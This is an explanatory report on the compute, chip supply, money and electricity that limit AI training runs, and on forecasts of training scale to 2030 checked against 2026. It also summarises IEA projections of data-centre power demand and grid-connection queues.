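# Compute and energy limits on AI development, and international cooperation over compute

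## Compute, electricity and who has them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by running the function on enormous amounts of text and other data and correcting it a little each time. The work is ordinary arithmetic, but there is so much of it that developers need buildings full of specialised processors. In AI, "compute" means both this arithmetic and the stock of processors that can do it.

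AI processors are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and most are in the United States. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires chips, power and money. Few countries have all three, so some governments have begun to share compute or discuss sharing it.

### Training, experiments and inference

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training a recent frontier model, which means setting its parameters, takes about 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, training would take about 400 million years. The largest training run in Epoch AI's public records, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon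 Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot's answer at very roughly 10^14 FLOP, so one training run takes as much computation as a trillion answers, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. AI agents, which work through long tasks such as writing software, need far more per request. A post on the OECD's AI site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and inference to printing copies, which costs more as the readership grows. Countries thinking of pooling resources could therefore share the training and each run their own inference.

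The comparison leaves out the compute that developers spend on experiments, including small trial runs, failed designs and unreleased models. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run made up less than a quarter of all research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI divided AI's power demand about equally among training, experiments and inference. The two findings don't quite agree, perhaps because "training" in the earlier estimate includes more than the last run of a released model. Both suggest that a single training run uses much less compute than the whole process of developing a model.

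### Chips, watts and watt-hours

An AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000, is the usual point of reference. Google and Amazon design their own chips. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of binary digits, or bits, used for each number roughly doubles the speed.

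Companies own different kinds of chips, so analysts convert them into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100 equivalents. This method compares only peak speed on paper, but memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for inference. When Epoch AI included these in an index, it found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold, according to its *AI chips* page.

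Electricity is measured in units of power and units of energy, which people often mix up. Power is the rate at which a machine draws energy, measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1 kW heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh and a terawatt-hour (TWh) a billion. A data centre that drew 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh.

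The required size of cables, transformers and generators depends on power, while most of the bill is for energy. A region can have ample energy over the year and still lack the power for one more large customer on a hot afternoon. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page, all the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State.

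### The cost of one training run

Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. That is about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, judging by Epoch AI's table of computing clusters. Suppose also that the chips average 40% of their peak speed because they spend some time waiting for data or for one another, that each accounts for 1.4 kW, including cooling, that electricity costs 7.5 cents per kWh, and that a chip rents for $2 an hour.

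| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds | about 2.9 million chip-days |
| Length of the run | 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100,000 chips | about 29 days |
| Power | 100,000 × 1.4 kW | 140 MW |
| Energy | 140 MW × 694 hours | about 97 GWh |
| Electricity bill | 97 million kWh × $0.075 | about $7 million |
| Rent | 69 million chip-hours × $2 | about $140 million |

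Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household uses about 29 kWh a day. The run would draw as much power as about 116,000 households, and over its 29 days it would use as much energy as 9,200 households do in a year. A cluster of this size was the largest in the world in September 2024, when xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 H100 equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

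The 1.4 kW figure combines the H100's 700-watt draw at full load, cited in Masley's *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, with Epoch AI's estimate that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The second input is less firm, since a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives the chips only 40% of a site's power, which would raise the figure to 1.75 kW. Newer chips lower it because they do more work per watt. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or 1.1 kW each. The numerical precision used in training affects the estimates more. Large developers now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and if the chips still reached 40% of their peak, that would cut the run to about two weeks and halve both bills.

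The rent of $2 an hour fits January 2026 but is already out of date. By August, renting an H100 cost close to $3 an hour, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the price tracker Silicon Data. Another data series, in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, shows a rise of 35% since January. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 without a long contract since 1 October. The run would cost $208 million at $3 and about $312 million at $4.50, though a customer renting 100,000 chips would presumably bargain.

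Electricity is a small part of the cost at any of these prices. The rent normally includes it, and it makes up about 5% of the total at $2 an hour and less than 4% at $3. It is also a small expense for buyers, since a chip that cost $34,000 uses about $920 worth of electricity in a year. If the price of power doubled, the run would cost $7 million more, which would be very unlikely to make a developer cancel it.

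By this calculation, a developer can afford the power. But the price per kWh is a poor guide to whether 140 MW is available at a suitable site this year, and chips that arrive before the electricity does sit in a warehouse. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs so little next to hardware that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power, but also notes that a shortage of grid connections has held companies back and pushed them towards gas turbines on their own sites.

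### Where the chips are

Epoch AI has published two sets of figures on countries' shares of compute. The older set is based on a list of known computing clusters. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power on that list and China had 15%. The OECD post gives nearly the same shares for October 2025 and puts Europe at 5%.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used the cluster data, note that it covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and they treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The shares include only the machines that Epoch AI could find, so a country whose companies publish little will appear to have less computing capacity than it does.

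The newer figures, from October 2026, are based on customs records and domestic production, so they don't depend on finding individual data centres. They put 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. India has 1.6%, according to a Hindi explainer on the same data from the Indian news outlet ABP Live. China's apparent drop from 15% to 10% may largely reflect the change of method, but the American lead does seem to be growing. The United States took 60–63% of each year's new compute between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which discusses the figures.

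China looks much stronger when measured by its number of chips or computing hubs than by its computing power. It received 18% of the world's AI chips by number in the same data, but many were weak. An Oxford University report that GZERO Media summarised in September 2026 found that American companies ran 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. That puts the American lead over China at little more than two to one, compared with seven to one in the customs data. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents entered China illegally up to the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

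Location is also a poor guide to control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the older country shares, notes that customers can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 was in data centres that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ownership is more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so the owners are often not the users. A chip in Malaysia can belong to an American company and train a Chinese model, so a table could count it under any of the three countries, depending on whether it sorts chips by location, owner or user.

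The world total is less disputed. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that 12 to 16 million of these were running and the rest were still on their way into data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 17.1 million. Sixteen million could in principle finish the example run in under five hours. If Europe's 5% share holds for the whole stock, it amounts to 800,000 H100 equivalents, eight times what the example run needs. But those chips are spread across many sites and owners, and most are presumably in use for something else. Even the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for things like choosing which posts and advertisements people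 see.

### Chips, electricity, money and time

Any of four things can hold up a developer, and having plenty of one doesn't always make up for a lack of another.

Most of the leading AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. Nearly all the best chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. The computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. A company can grow faster than the supply only by taking a larger share of it. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80%.

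Electricity limits a developer when a site can't get enough power by the time the chips arrive, even if the country generates plenty.

Money limits most governments and companies well before either of these does. A medium-sized state could afford a single run at $140 million or $300 million, but keeping up is much harder. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page. At $3 an hour, that would rent the example's cluster for nearly fifty such runs.

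A developer with fewer chips or less power can train for longer instead, up to a point. With 50,000 chips, the example run would need only 70 MW but would take 58 days, with the same chip-hours, energy and cost. However, many training runs already last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects them to lengthen only slowly, because methods improve so fast that a developer who waits too long finishes with an outdated model. Building a data centre also takes time. Using gas turbines and working very quickly, xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days, about four times as long as the example run would take there.

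## Forecasts of how large training runs can grow by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the record had been growing roughly fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by about 4,000, to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 2,000 times the size of the example in the previous section. Such a run would be about as many times larger than GPT-4's as GPT-4's was than GPT-2's. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and GPT-2 was a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text.

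The researchers wanted to know whether something physical would stop this growth first. They examined four constraints: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency (unavoidable delays within the computation). They projected each one to 2030 and calculated the largest run it would allow. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with electricity the tightest limit and chips the next. They did not try to predict whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the hardware would cost. The table gives their ranges. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word.

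| Constraint | Projection for 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for one run | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | delays typical of current chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

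### Electricity for one run

To estimate how much power a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need in 2030, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But by 2030 chips would do about four times as much work per watt, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that, and the run would last three times as long. Together these factors reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's draw, or about 6 GW.

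The longer duration is the weakest of these assumptions. Tripling Llama's 72-day training time gives about seven months, and fitting the 2030 run into a 5 GW site would take more than 300 days. According to another part of the same study, runs will probably not exceed six months unless hardware or software progress slows. If the 2030 run had to finish in 72 days, it would need 17 or 18 GW.

The researchers based their range for single-site power supply on plans that companies were already discussing. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering a 5 GW campus. For a run spread over several sites, the researchers projected that total American data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW, and subtracted 60 GW for uses other than AI. They guessed that the best-supplied company would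 have a third of the remaining 30 GW and could put 80% of its share into one run, which comes to 8 GW.

That 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 20% a year, the total would reach about 119 GW and the amount left for AI would nearly double. This helps explain why the range for training across several sites is 2 to 45 GW. The network links between sites looked less limiting than power, allowing runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

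### Chips and data

Epoch AI expected annual production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The pace depended on two scarce inputs: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one module. Epoch added up production through 2030, allowed for faster chips each year, and assumed that one developer would get between 10% and 40% of the stock. In its middle case, one training run could use 100 million H100 equivalents and reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need only about 20 million.

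The data limit is based on a rule from DeepMind's 2022 experiments with a model called Chinchilla: a developer gets the most out of a given amount of compute by using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With D tokens, the best model therefore has D/20 parameters. Training it takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D² operations, so twice the data supports four times the compute.

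The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates, which by this formula supports a run of about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of 2 × 10^29 would need some 820 trillion. The researchers looked to images and video to close the gap. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which would add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. But the 22 is a guess from a range of 2 to 290, and nobody knew how much training on video would improve a model's reasoning. The calculation leaves out synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. The researchers thought synthetic data could remove the limit altogether, though using it would roughly double the compute for a run, and they warned that relying on it heavily might make models worse.

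### The latency limit

Even a developer with unlimited chips and power could not finish a training run instantly, because some of its steps have to happen in order. Training works through the data in batches. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's parameters, and the next batch has to use the adjusted values. Thousands of chips can share the work within a batch, but they can't start on the next one early. A model also consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. So a run has a minimum length:

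minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × minimum time per layer

Epoch AI estimated the time per layer from measurements on Nvidia hardware. Each batch of data passes through every layer twice, once to make predictions and once to trace the errors back, and the two passes together take eight matrix multiplications in sequence. A chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) for each multiplication, however small, and the eight chips in a server need another 9.2 microseconds to exchange the results. At 13.7 microseconds each, the eight multiplications take about 110 microseconds, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120.

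They then estimated that the largest model that could finish training in nine months, with batches of 60 million tokens (supposedly the size used for GPT-4), would have 700 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model needs 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, or about 233 million batches. Nine months is about 23 million seconds, so each batch can take a tenth of a second, which is enough for a little over 800 layers at 120 microseconds each. The whole run would take about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

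A larger model takes longer to train because it needs more data and has more layers. The researchers assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, N. If the batch size is fixed, the minimum training time then grows in proportion to N^(4/3) and the compute in proportion to N². Ten times the compute therefore makes the minimum training time about 4.6 times as long, however many chips are used.

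A training run can use larger batches so that it needs fewer of them, but this helps only up to a point. The software calculates each adjustment to the parameters by averaging over the examples in a batch. If the batch is small, the average is noisy, and more examples make it more accurate. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the average is already close to correct, so doubling the batch doubles the compute for nearly the same adjustment.

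The figure of 6 × 10^31 is also optimistic because it counts only delays within a server. In the study's example cluster of 300 million H100s, many servers have to exchange results after each multiplication, which raises the time per layer to 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP. The limit would be higher if the critical batch size grows with the model, as some researchers conjecture. The study's final range includes this possibility, and its lower end is still 15 times as large as the run forecast for 2030.

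### Later forecasts

Three later forecasts start from trends. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated how much power the largest run would draw in 2030 if current growth continued, without modelling in detail whether anyone could supply it. The largest runs at the time drew a little over 100 MW. Training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, but power draw was growing more slowly because chips were becoming more efficient and runs were getting longer. Epoch AI and EPRI expected runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, compared with 26% to 50% in the past, so more of the growth in compute would have to come from extra power. They forecast that power draw would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year and reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

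The forecasters acknowledge that developers who don't want longer runs could instead accept slower growth in compute. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that longer training times had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If training runs stop getting longer, that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates the growth of supercomputers rather than of training runs. The number of chips in the leading AI supercomputer and the speed of each chip had both grown 1.6-fold a year, so total performance doubled about every nine months. If these trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Seven doublings from the performance of xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in early 2025, would give about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per second with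 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 100 days of training would come to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, or nearly twice as much with 8-bit numbers. These totals are similar to those from the other method, though the two methods are quite different.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models when it was written. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that is 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The report expects data to be less of an obstacle, because a growing share of training uses compute to generate its own data. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

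The report assumes that training runs will grow four- to fivefold a year while the world's total AI computing power grows only 2.3-fold. It describes this as possible because a single frontier run occupied just 2.5% of the installed chips, but that room for growth would run out quickly. If compute per run grows 4.5-fold a year and runs lengthen by 15% a year, one company's run would occupy about 36% of the world's AI chips after five years. The 2024 study estimated that a single run might get 16% to 40%.

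### The forecasts against 2026

In September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's public data was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, probably exceeded it. The New York Times put Astra's training at nearly 10^27 calculations, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips.

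The two figures are consistent. The chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. They would draw about 215 MW before cooling, judging by the power and computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, which uses the same kind of chips.

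The largest sites have grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of power for its computing hardware in November 2026, Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing power in the same table, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. The comparison below uses the estimate just given for the power of GPT-6 Astra's run.

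| Trend or forecast | Expected value | Value in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run, growing fourfold a year from August 2024 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP in September | nearly 10^27 FLOP |
| Power of the largest run, growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from just over 100 MW | at least 220 to 290 MW after one year | about 215 MW |
| Computing power of the largest site, doubling every nine months from early 2025 | about 700,000 H100 equivalents in July | about 1.1 million |
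| Power of the largest site | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | 1.04 GW in November |
| World AI computing power | 2.3-fold growth a year | 2.6-fold |

The hardware forecasts look too low so far. A single site passed 1 GW more than three years before 2030. The 2024 study's middle estimate of 30 GW for AI in American data centres in 2030 also looks small, since AI used about that much capacity worldwide at the end of 2025, and roughly 70% of the chips were in the United States. Chip supply is also ahead of the forecast. If the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grow 2.3-fold a year, there will be about 560 million by the end of 2029. If one run used 26% of them, the study's middle estimate, it would have about 146 million, compared with the 100 million the study projected.

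Forecasts for particular sites have been less reliable. Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027. The November ranking puts Fairwater's completion in the second quarter of 2028, at 2,263 MW. By then, the largest site would have taken about 17 months to double, whereas the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site would reach about 6 GW in June 2030 at the slower pace and about 22 GW at the faster one. The 9 GW in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is between the two. The list of planned sites includes only those where construction has started, so a larger site may still be added for 2028.

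Whether the largest single runs have grown as fast as forecast depends on the starting point. GPT-6 Astra is almost exactly on the line for fourfold annual growth from August 2024. But Grok 4 was well above that line in July 2025, and the record for training compute only about doubled over the next 14 months. If the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports since 2020 had continued from Grok 4, the record would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Companies disclose little about their training, so a larger run may have gone unannounced. Still, Dror Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart based on Epoch AI's model database, showed the largest run drawing just over 100 MW in August 2026, about where the EPRI forecast started.

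### Why runs no longer grow with the data centres

Colossus 2 could support a training run far larger than the largest known one. At 40% of its peak speed, it would perform almost 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. GPT-6 Astra's chips made up about 2% of those running worldwide at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of those running when it trained. So the share of the world's running chips used by one run has not risen from 2.5%, although *AI in 2030* implied that it would, and it may have fallen.

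Part of the reason is that AI companies now have so many users. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025, about half of that capacity went to inference and the rest to research. If final training runs again took less than a quarter of the research half, they used less than an eighth of OpenAI's total capacity. That is fairly close to the share for GPT-6 Astra, whose chips amounted to about 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

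The 2024 study assumed a much larger share, with 80% of a company's power going to its largest run. It reached this figure by assuming that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did. If this year's run is four times as large, serving and training should then split the total one to four. This calculation leaves out experiments and assumes that user demand follows from the size of the last run. If the largest run received 15% of the company's power instead of 80%, the power available for it would fall from the study's 8 GW to 1.5 GW. By the study's conversion, that would support a run of about 6 × 10^28 FLOP.

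The forecast was about what a company could do if it wanted to, so this doesn't refute it. But using most of a company's chips for one run has become harder to justify, as GPT-5 shows. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Instead, it used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, which You thinks "would be pretty irresponsible" when users and experiments needed them. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold every year.

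OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. In reinforcement learning, a pretrained model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026. OpenAI's o3, which had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5, had a higher pretraining loss (0.902 versus 0.876), meaning it was worse at predicting text. Yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (149 versus 137). Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

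Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, and Epoch AI and EPRI expected it to keep total training compute growing. But much of that compute is used to generate attempts at tasks, which is the same computation as inference. Separate groups of chips can generate these attempts without exchanging results after every layer, so reinforcement learning creates less need for a single very large cluster.

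Pretraining compute may be growing again. Epoch AI's researchers predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The reported training total for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that, although it doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia and OpenAI plan to bring 400,000 chips online for later models. If OpenAI used all of them for a single run as long as GPT-6 Astra's, that run would use 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

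Training runs would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to get from 10^27 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. The computing power of the largest site has grown almost that fast, doubling every seven months. But the largest site that Epoch AI projects for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents. That would be growth of only about 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2. Unless companies build faster than that, they will reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP only by spreading runs over several sites, training for longer or giving a single run a much larger share of their chips than they do now.

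## Where electricity grids run out: the International Energy Agency's count of AI data centres

An AI site of 1 GW or more needs a local grid with that much power to spare. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has been counting these sites and projecting their electricity use. The totals are small compared with the world's electricity supply, but in a few places the proposed sites would need more power than all existing customers use at peak demand.

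### The satellite count

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, covers 93 data centres designed for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months and reached 17 GW in September, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) puts the starting point at under 2 GW and describes the sites as still under construction or expanding. Once complete, they should have a capacity of about 50 GW. Tenfold growth in two years means doubling roughly every seven months, about as fast as the computing power of the largest single site doubles.

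The 17 GW figure is an estimate, not a metered reading. For an earlier count in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), analysts measured the finished floor space at 21 large American sites and estimated capacity from it. The total had tripled in 18 months to just over 6 GW. The November count seems to use a similar method, since Asianet Newsable calls its result "inferred potential capacity". A finished hall may still lack chips or a power line, so these figures probably exceed actual electricity use. They also leave out a lot of AI computing in older and smaller buildings, which Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 30 GW includes.

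### From 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours

The world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than the year before, and use by AI-focused sites rose 50%. The world generated 32,402 TWh in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so data centres used about 1.5% of it. The November outlook projects that their use will double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, or about 3% of the total, with AI sites accounting for three-quarters of the increase.

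The 1,000 TWh comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes that governments follow through on the policies they have announced. The IEA also publishes a Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures in force by August 2026, as Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) explains. The choice of scenario matters a great deal for coal or electric cars, but for data centres it probably matters less than the number of servers, because the IEA bases its electricity estimates on the IT industry's projections of server shipments.

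In the April report's central case, yearly shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year, whereas Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed at least 30%. If chipmakers beat the industry's projections, the 1,000 TWh figure will be too low.

The IEA's 2025 report included a "Lift-Off" case in which data centres' electricity consumption tripled by 2030. In April the agency judged such rapid growth less likely this decade because of shortages of grid connections, electrical equipment and memory chips, though it sees more scope for unexpectedly fast growth after 2030. Its central projection for 2030 has therefore hardly changed during an enormous investment boom. *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the first report, points out that it rose only from 945 TWh in the 2025 report to 950 TWh in April. Even the step to 1,000 TWh may be smaller than it looks, since the April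 report already put the generation needed to supply data centres above that level, presumably because it included transmission losses.

The 93 sites allow a rough check of the IEA's projection. EPRI found that large cloud companies' data centres draw on average 75% of the power their grid connections allow. At that rate, the remaining 33 GW would add about 217 TWh a year, more than half of the increase the IEA expects from AI. Much of the projected growth is therefore at sites where construction has already begun.

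### How 3% of the world's electricity can fill a grid

Developers build data centres close together, which makes their growing demand for electricity harder to supply. An extra 515 TWh by 2030 would be easy to supply if it were spread evenly over the planet, since the IEA expects data centres to account for slightly less than a tenth of all growth in electricity demand up to then. But developers want fibre-optic cables, skilled workers, tax breaks and customers nearby, and places that have these attract more data centres. The IEA defines a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centres within a 100 km radius. Clusters hold about 60% of world capacity, and in the states and metropolitan areas around them, data centres can use 20% to 30% of all electricity.

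Nineteen of the 21 large American sites in the April study are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. AI training could take place far from any city, because it doesn't require quick responses to users.

The grid must also be ready for its busiest hour. Data centres used an average of about 55 GW in 2025, while Tom's Hardware puts their present capacity at 120 GW. Part of the gap is due to timing, but operators also request larger connections than they need at first and fill the halls gradually. The utility has to reserve the full amount because it can't know when they will use it.

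In the November outlook, Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland stand out because their planned data centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand that the grid can support. Northern Virginia is the world's most important data centre region, and practically all its planned projects are inside or right beside the existing cluster. In Texas, most of the new capacity would form new clusters around Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin, and some would be built near gas fields and other energy sources.

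Denmark and Finland are outside Europe's traditional data centre hubs of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. Developers are now spreading out more in Europe than elsewhere, which probably moves some of the pressure onto small national grids. A 1 GW site running all year would use about 1,460 kWh for each of Denmark's six million inhabitants.

### Queues for a connection

A developer who wants a large electricity supply applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the lines and power stations can carry the load and what it would have to build first. Waits of five to ten years for a connection are common in many jurisdictions, according to the IEA, while a data centre takes one to two years to build. The table compares some queues with the highest demand recorded on each grid.

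| Place | Power requested or proposed | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, December 2024 | 63 GW | 85 GW |
| Texas, April 2025 | 130 GW | 85 GW |
| Texas, January 2026 | over 230 GW | 85 GW |
| United Kingdom | 50 GW | 45 GW |
| Alberta, Canada | 16 GW | less than 16 GW |

The British figure is from the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* and covers 140 proposed schemes. The Texan figures include factories and other large users, though data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the first Texan figure.

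Most of the data centre capacity waiting for a grid connection will never be built. In Texas, developers have requested 160 GW for data centres alone, while the IEA expects the whole world to add only 120 GW by the end of the decade. The agency thinks some of the requests may be speculative. Speculative projects still do harm, because grid operators have to study them too and can't tell in advance which new lines will have paying customers. Alberta's operator responded by temporarily limiting new connections to 1.2 GW. Other places now ask for larger deposits, or connect projects in the order they are ready rather than the order they applied.

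Even with a shorter queue, the equipment would take just as long to arrive. A transformer, which changes the voltage between the transmission line and the site, takes two to three years to get. A large gas turbine takes about five. Solar and wind farms take one to five years, but according to Tom's Hardware the transmission lines can take three to five times as long.

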